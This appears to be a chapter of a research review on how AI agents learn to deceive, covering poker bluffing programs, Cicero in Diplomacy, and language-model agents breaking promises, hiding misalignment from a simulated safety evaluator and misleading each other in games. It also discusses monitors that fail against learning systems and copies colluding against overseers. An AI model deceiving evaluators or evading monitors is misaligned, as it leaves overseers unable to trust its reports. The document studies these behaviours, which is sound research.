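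In one run with 1,000 players in each role, the senders had twice as much at stake as the receivers. The liars died out first, and believing the senders then spread among the receivers, who won. When the receivers instead had twice as much at stake, the believers died out first. The senders all ended up telling the truth to receivers who disbelieved everything, and so misled them every time.

This fits the experiment with the frozen team, since in both cases the side that can no longer change gets exploited. The robots' genes kept mutating, so neither side got stuck, and they reached a stable mixture instead. The model's result may therefore have little bearing on systems that can rediscover an abandoned strategy, as most learning agents can.

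### Paying an agent to create false beliefs

A designer can also reward an agent directly for causing false beliefs. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. Four blue players know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red player must find and shoot him, and one green player collects wood. Only red can see everyone's role, and players can communicate only through their actions. Red and blue score 10 for a win and −10 for a loss. If time runs out, red gets 5 and blue gets −5.

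In four of their eight training runs, the researchers paid red a bonus for actions that would make an observer doubt that it was red. For an action *a*, let π_red(*a*), π_green(*a*) and π_blue(*a*) be the probabilities that a player of each colour would take it in the situation as the observer understands it. Let P(red), P(green) and P(blue) be what the observer currently believes about the player's colour. Then

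ρ = π_red(*a*) / [P(red) π_red(*a*) + P(green) π_green(*a*) + P(blue) π_blue(*a*)]

bonus = −log ρ.

By Bayes' rule, seeing the action multiplies the observer's probability that the player is red by ρ. The bonus is positive when that probability falls and negative when it rises. Red has no access to the observer's beliefs, so it learns in training to predict what other players predict about it.

Suppose a blue player thinks a stranger has a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. If the stranger fires a shot, which a red player would do 50% of the time and anyone else 10%, then ρ = 0.5/0.18 ≈ 2.8, the belief that the stranger is red rises to 56%, and the bonus is about −1.0. If the stranger walks to a tree instead, which a green player would do 80% of the time and anyone else 10%, then ρ = 0.1/0.24 ≈ 0.42, the belief that the stranger is red falls to 8%, and the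 bonus is about 0.9.

The researchers rescaled the bonus, halved it and added it to red's game reward, so that it made up roughly a quarter of the total. The bonus seems to have made blue's beliefs less accurate. By the end of training, blue players gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red received the bonus and 0.707 when it didn't. A player who ignored everything it saw and only counted how many players of each colour were in the game would give 0.659. But the uncertainty was about 0.07 or 0.08 either way, so it isn't clear that blue did worse than such a player.

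The effect on winning was small. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, so it still lost most of the time. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against a deceptive red but reached the same results in the end.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues think that deception may have helped red little in this game, or that it was too hard to discover by trial and error. The second explanation is plausible, because a disguise brings no reward until red also finds and shoots the general. Poker programs have learned to bluff from winnings alone, so agents don't always need a bonus to learn such behaviour.

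The neutral green player, however, became steadily more deceptive without any bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was pretending to be green, which made blue hostile to real green players, who then had to avoid looking green to survive. If so, one agent's deception led a neutral agent to learn to deceive. The researchers don't test this explanation, and it is hard to reconcile with green's behaviour in runs where red had not learned to disguise itself.

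### Agents that start with human language

Two experiments with human language show how much the reward and the listener still matter. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a model to bargain over books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each side. The model first learned to imitate several thousand dialogues between people. It then practised against a fixed copy of itself from that stage and was rewarded according to the value of the items it obtained.

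The researchers found many cases in which the trained model claimed to want an item worth nothing to it, so that it could later concede it. The reward included no term for lying. But people use the same trick, so the model could have learned it from the dialogues, and reinforcement learning may only have made it more frequent. As in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, the partner did not keep learning. The researchers kept it fixed because training both models made them drift away from human language. A partner that kept learning might have stopped treating every request as sincere.

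Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) rewarded the opposite behaviour in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used a game based on Among Us, in which crewmates must identify a hidden impostor and vote them out. The models already knew English but saw no examples of people playing. The researchers rewarded a crewmate for messages that made the other crewmates more confident about who the real impostor was, and trained the listeners to identify the impostor from the discussion.

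The crewmates learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence, and won about twice as often as crewmates trained with standard reinforcement learning. The reward is nearly the opposite of Aitchison and colleagues' bonus, since it encourages moving listeners' beliefs towards the truth. The rules of the game still gave the impostor a reason to mislead. This training also requires knowing who the impostor is, whereas an overseer most needs honest reports when it doesn't know the answer.

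### What restores honest signals

Making the robots share success was the most reliable way to prevent deception in the robot experiments. When Floreano and colleagues used colonies of ten cloned robots and bred from the best colonies, the robots found more food than colonies with disabled lights. In 12 of the 20 runs, they lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided the light. Both signals were informative, but colonies that signalled food scored higher, averaging 260 compared with 197.

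Robots evolved useful signals if they were clones or if their colony succeeded or failed together. Clones helped each other even when the researchers selected the best individuals, since a robot that fed its clones was helping copies of its own genes. Unrelated robots also signalled usefully when they shared their colony's success or failure. This offers an overseer little reassurance, because the shared reward that gives copies reason to be honest with each other would also make it easy for them to collude against a human.

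When receivers keep learning, senders no longer gain from lying, but communication may stop altogether. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this is especially likely early in training, when the sender's messages are nearly random. The receiver learns to ignore them, and later messages then have no effect. The paper proposes letting the sender pursue its own reward only if the receiver does at least as well by acting on the sender's messages as by doing something else.

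One test task involves recommendation letters. In the standard version, a third of a professor's students are strong, and an employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one. The professor wants as many students hired as possible. If the professor recommends everyone, the employer ignores the letters and hires nobody. If the professor recommends every strong student and slightly less than half of the weak ones, a recommended student is slightly more likely to be strong than weak. The employer then hires everyone recommended, which is almost two thirds of the students and almost twice as many as if the professor were honest.

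So the restriction keeps the messages worth reading, but it doesn't make them honest. Nearly half the recommended students are weak, and the employer gains hardly anything from the letters. The professor also has to stick to the policy, because once the employer trusts the letters, the professor would benefit from recommending a few more weak students. Lin and colleagues can build the restriction into the sender's training, but an overseer can do this only if it controls that training.

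Continued learning can also leave agents open to manipulation. In the systems that Chelărescu reviews, agents can reward each other for behaviour they like, which helps groups escape situations where selfishness hurts everyone. An agent with different aims could use the same rewards to teach others habits that harm them. Most of the research assumed groups of similar agents, so it did not test this. Chelărescu's concern is still hypothetical, unlike the false messages in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment.

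Agents can therefore learn to deceive without human examples or a reward for deception, but reward-seeking alone did not reliably produce it. In the clearest cases, agents competed for something scarce, and the receivers already had good reason to trust a signal and were slow or unable to change. A monitor that developers train on honest work and then leave unchanged is much like the frozen team. Retraining it should help it detect lies it has already encountered, but if the system it monitors also keeps learning, these experiments don't show that honest reporting will return.

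## What happens when machines bluff each other in games?

In the experiments with robots and grids, lying worked best when receivers adapted slowly or not at all. In poker, both sides can keep adapting, but bluffing persists, settling at a rate that leaves the opponent unsure how to respond.

### Poker with three cards

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Harold Kuhn reduced poker to a game small enough to solve by hand. The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put 1 chip in the pot and draw a card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player then bets 1 more chip or checks (passes without betting).

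- After a bet, the second player either folds, losing the chip it put in, or calls by matching the bet. If it calls, the higher card wins.
- After a check, the second player can also check, and the higher card wins. If it bets instead, the first player has to call or fold.

The winner of a hand therefore gains 2 chips if somebody called a bet and 1 chip otherwise.

The game has many equilibria. In one, the first player always bets the king, always checks the queen, and bets the jack one time in three. A bet with the jack is a bluff, since the jack always loses when cards are compared. The first player draws jacks and kings equally often, so a quarter of its bets are bluffs.

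A second player who holds the queen and faces a bet loses 1 by folding. If it calls, it averages

(1/4 × 2) − (3/4 × 2) = −1,

so it has no reason to prefer either. In equilibrium it calls one time in three, which makes the first player equally indifferent about bluffing. A jack that checks always loses 1. A jack that bets loses 2 to a king and breaks even on average against a queen, which also comes to a loss of 1.

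If the first player checks, the second player always bets with a king and bluffs with a jack one time in three. The first player calls these bets with a queen two times in three. On average, the first player loses 1 chip with the jack, loses 1/3 of a chip with the queen and wins 7/6 with the king, which works out to a loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand across the three cards. Kuhn attributes this disadvantage to having to act first.

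The first player loses more if it bluffs at a different rate and the second player adjusts to it.

| How often the first player bets the jack | Share of its bets that are bluffs | Second player's best response with the queen | First player's average loss per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | Fold | 2/18 |
| One time in three | 1/4 | Call or fold | 1/18 |
| Two times in three | 2/5 | Call | 3/18 |
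| Always | 1/2 | Call | 5/18 |

A first player that never bluffs wins only 1 chip with each king, because the second player folds its queens, while one that always bluffs gets called and loses 2 chips with every jack. But if the second player follows its equilibrium strategy and calls with the queen one time in three, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand however often it bluffs, so the second player neither loses nor gains from extra bluffs.

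How often a player should bluff also depends on the size of the bet. If a player bets *b* into a pot of *P*, an opponent who can beat only a bluff breaks even by calling when bluffs make up *b*/(*P* + 2*b*) of the bets. That gives 1/4 for a bet of 1 into Kuhn's pot of 2, and 2/5 for a bet of twice the pot. Kuhn's game is too small for this pattern to hold at larger bets, and once the bet is at least twice the ante, the best strategies involve no bluffing.

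### How programs learn when to bluff

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. The strongest poker programs learn their strategies by playing against themselves, using a method called counterfactual regret minimisation.

The program starts by playing at random against itself. After each simulated hand, it reviews one player's decisions and calculates what every alternative would have earned, which it can do because it has the strategies for both sides. An action's regret is what it would have earned minus what the player's current mix of actions earns on average. The program adds up these regrets over many hands and chooses actions with higher totals more often.

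In Kuhn's game, suppose the first player bets the jack half the time and the second player always folds the queen. Betting the jack wins 1 from a queen and loses 2 to a king, for an average of −0.5, while checking earns −1. Mixing the two equally earns −0.75, so the regret for betting rises by 0.25 and the regret for checking falls by 0.25. The first player will bluff more. But a third of its bets are already bluffs, so with the queen the second player would lose 2/3 of a chip by calling and 1 by folding. The second player will therefore start to call, which makes bluffing less profitable.

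The two strategies can chase each other in this way, like the liars and believers in the coin-report game. In any two-player zero-sum game, however, their averages over all the simulated hands approach an equilibrium. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, report that they essentially solved a smaller two-player version of Texas hold'em, with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent could expect to win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from their program. (The big blind is a forced opening bet that serves as a unit of account.)

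Nobody has to tell such a program to bluff. Noam Brown, who helped create the two best-known poker programs, told the Wall Street Journal that people think bluffing is about looking into the other person's eyes, but "It's really about math" (Hernandez, 2019, *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually*).

### Libratus and Pluribus

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus, which played four leading professionals one-on-one in January 2017. Libratus first solved a simplified version of the game that treated similar hands and bet sizes as identical. During play it calculated a finer strategy for the later stages of each hand, and overnight it added responses to bet sizes its opponents had used. It mostly didn't try to exploit its opponents' mistakes, because that would have made its own play easier to exploit.

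Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand across 120,000 hands. It finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. It also beat Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, by 0.063 big blinds per hand.

Not every bluff worked. Card Player's *Poker Pros Climbing Out Of The Hole In Heads-Up Battle Against Machine* describes a hand in which Libratus held three eights, normally a strong hand, but the last shared card made a flush possible and anyone with a seven already had a straight. Libratus bet nearly 15,000 chips, about twice the pot. Dong Kim thought for a long time, then called with a straight and won. "I wasn't happy but meh, the bot will have bluffs here," Kim said. He couldn't read this particular hand, so he relied on his judgement of how often Libratus bluffed in such situations.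 With a bet of that size, Libratus could bluff about two times in five without making it profitable to call.

Pluribus extended the approach to six players. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) report that Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. Computing its basic strategy took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

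Before each decision after the opening round, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it might hold, and then acts on the hand it has. This stops it from betting in a way that gives its cards away. If it bet only with the best possible hand, opponents would always fold when it bet.

In one hand that Hernandez describes, Pluribus held an ace and a two that matched nothing on the table. It bet $800, then $2,400, then its last $6,550. Linus Loeliger, who had a pair of kings, called the first two bets but folded to the third, though he would have won by calling. The pot was about $7,200 before the last bet, so calling was worthwhile if he expected to win at least 32% of the time.

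### DeepNash in Stratego

Stratego hides much more information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where their opponent's pieces stand, but not what each piece is until it meets one of their own. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program trained entirely through self-play.

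Its learning method is designed to stop the strategies from circling. It gives each player a reference strategy and makes departures from it costly. If a player chooses action *a* with probability π(*a*), the reference strategy does so with probability π_ref(*a*), and the opponent's action *b* has the corresponding probabilities σ(*b*) and σ_ref(*b*), the adjusted reward is

*r* − η log[π(*a*)/π_ref(*a*)] + η log[σ(*b*)/σ_ref(*b*)].

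Here *r* is the ordinary reward and η sets the size of the penalty for departing from a reference strategy. Each player's penalty is added to the other player's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum. Learning continues until the strategies settle, and then those strategies become the new references.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, which has the same payoffs as the coin-report game with opposed interests. In that game's terms, the references start with the sender telling the truth 99.9% of the time and the receiver believing the sender 99.9% of the time. With η = 0.2, the first round settles with the sender telling the truth 26% of the time and the receiver believing 90% of the time. Continuing the calculation gives 39% and 47% in the second round, and 50% and 48% in the third. At equilibrium, both rates are 50%.

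DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, uses a neural network to learn approximate versions of these steps. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on the games site Gravon and rose to third in the site's all-time ranking. It also won more than 97% of its games against each of eight other Stratego programs.

In one match, DeepNash used an unrevealed Scout, a piece of rank 2, to chase an opponent's 8 as if the Scout were the 10, the highest piece. The opponent led the Scout towards its own Spy, a weak piece that can capture a 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy to the Scout.

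Unlike the poker player in Smith and colleagues' example, DeepNash might not act on a view of what its opponent will believe. It has no separate component that estimates those beliefs, though its network may have learned to estimate them. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe the play that way. We therefore can't tell from its skill at bluffing whether it plans around beliefs or has learned which moves tend to win.

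### Did Cicero deceive?

A bet implies that a player has good cards, but Diplomacy lets players say outright what they intend to do. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, negotiating in private messages before they reveal their moves simultaneously. Their promises aren't binding. Two players often share an interest against a third, so the game isn't zero-sum between them.

Meta's program Cicero, introduced in 2022, played Diplomacy against people online. One part of it predicted the other players' moves and planned its own. A language model then wrote messages based on the moves Cicero planned to make and the moves it was trying to get the recipient to make. Meta presented Cicero as largely honest. By design, a promise about a move should match Cicero's plan when it sent the message. However, Cicero kept revising its plans, so it could later break a promise that had matched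 its plan at the time.

*AI Deception* argues that Cicero deceived other players rather than merely changing its mind. In one game, playing France, it arranged with Germany to move into the North Sea and then told England that it would help defend that sea. In another, it attacked Russia despite an agreement. It also told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The attack on Russia is the weakest evidence of deception, because Cicero may have planned to keep the agreement when it made it. Cicero certainly invented the girlfriend, but its planning system dealt only with moves and did nothing to keep small talk true, so the language model may just have produced the sort of excuse people give. The promise to England is the hardest to reconcile with Meta's account, because Cicero had already arranged the opposite with Germany. A record of the moves Cicero was planning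 when it wrote to England would help settle the matter. If it was planning to attack, tying messages to plans failed to prevent a lie.

Cicero's messages may contribute less to its success than the dispute suggests. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero wins most of its games but concludes that it has not mastered persuasion. The paper also argues that a program would have to keep its words consistent with its actions to master the game.

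*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a model that Cicero relied on to value positions, and flags Diplomacy proposals that are likely to be deceptive. A successful deception in Diplomacy typically gains territory for one player at the other's expense, so detection can be based on who stands to gain as well as the content of the message. Judging who stands to gain requires a way to value the possible outcomes, which is much easier in a board game than in most work that people would want an AI to oversee.

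### Language models at poker

Cicero and the poker programs were each built for one game, but general-purpose language models have now played poker against each other too. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes a five-day contest among nine chatbots, which OpenAI's o3 won by playing the most consistently. Most of the models handled poker well but struggled with bluffing and basic mathematics. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, a benchmark that included DeepSeek V3.1, no model dominated. These models date from 2025, and later ones may play much better.

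In February 2026 Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle added poker and the hidden-role game Werewolf to Game Arena, where AI models compete in public. They included Werewolf partly to study deception in a setting where it does no harm. The top eight models on the poker leaderboard played a three-day knockout tournament of two-player no-limit hold'em (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

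A short tournament is weak evidence of skill, because luck matters so much in poker. Even after 10,000 hands and a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus's average win of 0.048 big blinds per hand had a standard error of 0.025. *Poker Arena*, another test of language models, runs 50 sessions of 1,000 hands with seven models. It also scores nine aspects of their play, such as how well they choose bet sizes.

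Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, examined the models' written reasoning as well as their results. They trained a model to imitate good play and then rewarded it for individual decisions. Its reasoning improved in style, but its play still fell short of game-theoretic strategy. They got better results by letting a model consult a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium strategies. With a solver, a language model can therefore bluff well without having learned the mathematics itself. The training result also points to a risk in monitoring a model by reading its reasoning, which can come to sound more expert than its decisions are.

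### Limiting losses and learning the truth

In Kuhn's game, a second player holding a queen can know its opponent's strategy exactly and still not know whether a particular bet is a bluff. Its best guess is always that the bet is genuine, and that guess is wrong one time in four. The second player still wins 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. But the result of a single hand typically varies by about 1.35 chips, so it takes around 2,400 hands for the expected total winnings to reach twice the typical random variation in that total.

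Kim called a bluff and Loeliger folded the better hand, and either choice could have been reasonable given how often the programs bluffed. A poker player can make up for a bad fold later. But an overseer deciding whether to release an AI model may need to get that one decision right, because a policy that is good on average may not make up for approving a dangerous system.

Unlike poker players, overseers can demand evidence, run the same situation again or examine a system's internal states. Suppose a quarter of reports are false, and an activation probe flags 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. A flagged report then has a 75% chance of being false, and an unflagged one about a 4% chance. Trusting the probe instead of accepting every report would cut wrong verdicts from 25% to 10%, as long as the system doesn't learn to evade it.

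Poker players also have advantages that an overseer may lack. Both players know the rules and the deck, so the second player can work out that a quarter of the bets are bluffs. An overseer may not know what a system is capable of hiding, or how often systems like it lie. A poker player who calls a final bet also gets to see whether it was a bluff, while an overseer may never discover that a report about complicated software was false.

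The guarantee against large losses also depends on having two players with exactly opposed interests, but oversight usually involves at least three parties. Brown and Sandholm point out that when more than two players each work out an equilibrium separately, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. In their example, players choose points on a ring and try to stay far apart. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, and players who choose separately are unlikely to pick the same one. Pluribus won without such a guarantee. When five copies of it played against one person, they couldn't deliberately collude because they used a fixed strategy and didn't know who their opponents were. AI systems that remember past dealings or recognise each other don't have those limits.

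Finally, poker programs learn from an enormous number of hands with known payoffs. Regret minimisation works because the program can calculate what every alternative would have earned. An overseer who never finds out whether a report was true can't calculate how much harm trusting it did.

In debate, the judge's verdicts determine the debaters' rewards. If the judge can't check certain claims, debaters trained through self-play may learn to make false ones as often as it benefits them, much as poker programs learn how often to bluff.

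## Do language-model agents deceive each other without being told to?

A poker program has to discover bluffing by playing, but a language model has already learned from its training text how people lie. Researchers have put models in situations where they could gain by misleading another model, and let them decide whether to do it. The models often did, but the reported rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from the choice of game, the wording of the prompts and what the researchers counted as deception.

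### Breaking an assigned promise

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six classic games, mostly with three to five players. The prompt gave a model the rules, an action it had supposedly announced and the other players' announcements. The model then chose its real action in private. On average, the models broke the promise in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

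Some of these broken promises hurt nobody. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a player who volunteers gets nothing, while the others get $1 each if somebody volunteers and lose $5 each if nobody does. If two players have promised to volunteer, one can back out and gain $1 at no cost to anyone.

In the public goods game, a player can profit from a broken promise only at the group's expense. Each player has five tokens, and the game multiplies all contributions to a shared pool by 1.5 and divides the pool equally among the players. With five players, a player who promises all five tokens and gives none gains 3.5 tokens, while the other four lose 1.5 each.

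Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when doing so would benefit them without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would benefit them but harm the group. The models may have taken some account of the other players, but harmless and harmful opportunities mostly arise in different games, which could explain part of the gap.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations for 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, though, so a model may have noticed without saying so.

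These broken promises were probably not deceptions. The researchers chose the announcements, so the models had not tried to make anyone believe them. The prompt also gave each model the goal of maximising its payout, and no reason to think that keeping promises mattered.

### Planning to break a promise

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the agents make their own promises. Groups of five played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan of what it would announce and what it would do. The agents made their announcements one after another and then chose their actions. If an agent planned one action, announced another and then followed its plan, the researchers classed the broken promise as premeditated. If it announced the action it had planned but then took a different one, they classed it as impulsive.

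In the conditions where the models broke the most promises, more than 90% of the breaches were premeditated. But none of the three models was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 broke no promises in a game where everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, but broke 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% in a game about overfishing to 98.6% in a game about going to a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half the players go.

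The Diner's Dilemma shows why a count of broken promises can mislead. Five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 worth of enjoyment and costs $8, and a cheap one gives $5 worth and costs $2. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains $5 of enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more, so switching always leaves that diner better off.

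GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their promises in this game. They promised to order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned $2 each. Llama agents broke 98.4% of theirs, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and earned an average of $2.99. The rates are similar, but the GPT agents were trying to profit at the others' expense, while it is hard to see what the Llama agents could gain from their false announcements.

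The GPT agents probably didn't fool each other for long either. After each round, agents rated their trust in the others from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the other player would definitely lie or defect. The GPT agents' ratings stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2. With trust this low, most of their later promises, even if meant to deceive, didn't succeed.

Other agents changed their behaviour as the rounds went on. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every promise in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. In the public goods game, both Claude and GPT agents went from breaking nearly all their promises to breaking fewer than one in ten. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the share of promises that GPT agents broke rose from 10% to between 33% and 38%.

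When different models played together, some did much worse than others. A single Llama agent dining with four Claude agents earned an average of $0.02 a round, while each Claude agent earned $2.62. We would expect those payoffs if the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT treat them as non-binding. When Llama spoke last, after hearing all the others, its earnings fell to −$0.10. It didn't learn to protect itself within ten rounds.

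Claude and GPT agents dining together did not exploit each other. At first, both usually promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their trust ratings had risen to about 4. They still did not cooperate by ordering the cheap dish, and they earned only $2 each.

The prompt may have encouraged some of the premeditation. It told agents to maximise their outcome and asked separately what they planned to do and what they would say, which suggests that the two might differ.

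### Free conversation

Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, tested how much the format mattered by putting GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources. The agents could write anything to each other, and their goals were part of a story. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy.

Agents with fully aligned goals deceived in 28.65% of their messages, more than agents with competing goals (21.65%) or mixed goals (19.31%). This seems to contradict the robot experiments, in which shared success made signals honest. But the competing agents often stopped talking and hoarded resources instead, so they had fewer chances to lie.

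The competing agents also planned more of their deception. Their premeditated rounds outnumbered their impulsive ones by about four to one, and the ratio was reversed for the aligned agents. In 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds, the plan was to withhold something and no message was deceptive, so someone who read only the messages would miss the deception.

Invented claims became two to seven times more common from the early rounds to the late ones, as the settlement's supplies ran down. Scarcity may therefore lead agents to mislead each other even when they share a goal.

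Models also deceived each other when bidding for art, without being instructed to. *Do Language Models Deceive?* reports deception in 44% of competitive interactions. The models' private reasoning differed from what they said publicly, and they labelled their own tactics, which included pretending not to be interested. Human bidders also feign disinterest, and experienced rivals expect it, so some of the models' behaviour is closer to bluffing than to betraying trust.

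*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a game about sustainability said they would do next turn with what they did. Agents without permission to lie made false declarations 44% of the time, and agents with permission did so 65% of the time. Betraying a peaceful commitment was rare, at 0.4% to 2% of declarations. This method can't distinguish a lie from a change of mind, so the rate of lying may be lower.

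### When the prompt describes a schemer

Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, reports that four models chose deception over confession every time in a game where one model played an AI system undergoing a safety evaluation and another played the evaluator. The first model could confess that it was misaligned or try to hide it, and its score depended on the evaluator's decision.

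| | Evaluator approves | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model confesses | 5 | 0 |
| Model deceives | 15 | −10 |

If deception succeeds with probability *p*, it earns an average of 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 10 points, which is more than the 5 points for a successful confession when *p* is above 60%. Three of the four models fooled the evaluator every time, so deception earned them more points than confessing would have.

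Pham describes this condition as unprompted because the instructions let the model choose whether to confess or deceive. But the instructions also described the model as misaligned and skilled at lying because of faulty training. They forbade it to reveal which option it had chosen until the evaluator had decided, which is hard to reconcile with confessing at all. The result shows that models will play a deceptive character when the prompt describes one and rewards the deception, but it is little evidence of what they would do otherwise.

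In Pham's other, more informative game, one model played Maya, a food blogger advising a tourist who wanted authentic Hawaiian food. Maya knew of a restaurant that suited the tourist, but would earn a 20% commission for recommending a different one. The prompt included an instruction to balance business needs against her reputation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended the restaurant that paid the commission in 85% of trials when the tourist fully trusted Maya and both could see their past consultations. In some conditions, other models recommended it much less often.

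Role-play may still explain part of this. In the prompt, critics had accused Maya of recommending only her sponsors, so a model that favoured the sponsor was acting in character. Also, because the sponsor served some authentic dishes, a recommendation could mislead without containing a false statement.

### Revising a strategy after losing

An agent that keeps notes can also learn from its results without further training. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the Bidding Arena, a set of 50 simulated contests for contracts. Two bidders each had a private profile of their true abilities, costs and limitations. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bidders' claims, and an auditor, who compared those claims with the profiles.

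After a contest, the bidder reviewed what both sides said and rewrote its own instructions once. The table shows the results for prompts that neither permitted nor forbade deception.

| Model | Contests won before revision | Contests won after | Turns with deception before | Turns with deception after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
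| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Every model deceived more and won more. The models' notes suggest that much of this deception was deliberate. When the models could revise freely, Gemini explicitly chose deception 80% of the time and Qwen 60%.

It's less clear that deception caused the wins, because revising the instructions could also make a bid more persuasive in honest ways. When told to revise towards honesty, Gemini won every contest and deceived in only about 40% of its turns. But with the same instruction, Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 among agents that revised without guidance.

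Deceptive strategies seemed to transfer better than honest ones. The researchers took strategies developed in one contest and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after revising towards deception, but Qwen won 67% after revising towards honesty. A false claim of relevant experience can work on almost any client, whereas an honest bid has to fit what the bidder can do.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once a population uses it, a few agents with a different strategy can't displace it. The experiment doesn't test this, since each agent revised its instructions only once and no population of strategies competed over time. The client also couldn't learn from bad contracts or check references, and lying is easier when the target can't adapt, as in the experiment with the frozen team.

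### Vague answers in Among Us

Hidden-role games require some players to deceive, so they show how models do it and whether it works. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, each with four to eight players, and Llama 3.2 played every role. The model had no special training for the game, unlike the crewmates that Sarkar and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. Impostors killed crewmates in secret, and after each discussion the survivors could vote someone out.

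Outright lies were rare. Of the statements classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocations, meaning vague or evasive answers such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Another 2.2% were false statements, and 0.7% concealed a relevant fact. The remaining 6% were incomplete or impossible to classify.

None of these forms of deception reliably predicted who won. Impostors won most games, but their advantage depended mainly on how many of them there were. Crewmates did better when they voted more players out, and talking more didn't help them.

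Equivocation was more common in games where the players voted out more people. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion. But a game with more votes also has more discussions, and so more statements that could be vague.

Treating vagueness as deception is also a problem because equivocation was the most common label for crewmates too, and they had no secret role to hide. A crewmate near Storage who really saw nothing would give the same answer as an impostor. The 91.2% figure may therefore partly measure how vaguely Llama 3.2 talks.

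### An innocent agent voted out

Agents can also suspect each other wrongly, as happened in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents with their own computers work together and share a group chat. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a contest in which 12 agents built a role-playing game together. Each day every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur. Saboteurs had to slip references to eggs into the role-playing game without the others noticing, and the group could vote out anyone it suspected.

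GPT-5 was not a saboteur, but it had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the other agents wary. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was so convinced of GPT-5's guilt that it claimed to find the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in a script GPT-5 had written. The other agents all agreed and voted GPT-5 out unanimously, and GPT-5 apologised.

These agents went along with one accuser, so their agreement added little to a single judgement. The same is true of critics that are copies of one model, and could be true of AI monitors that read each other's reports before writing their own.

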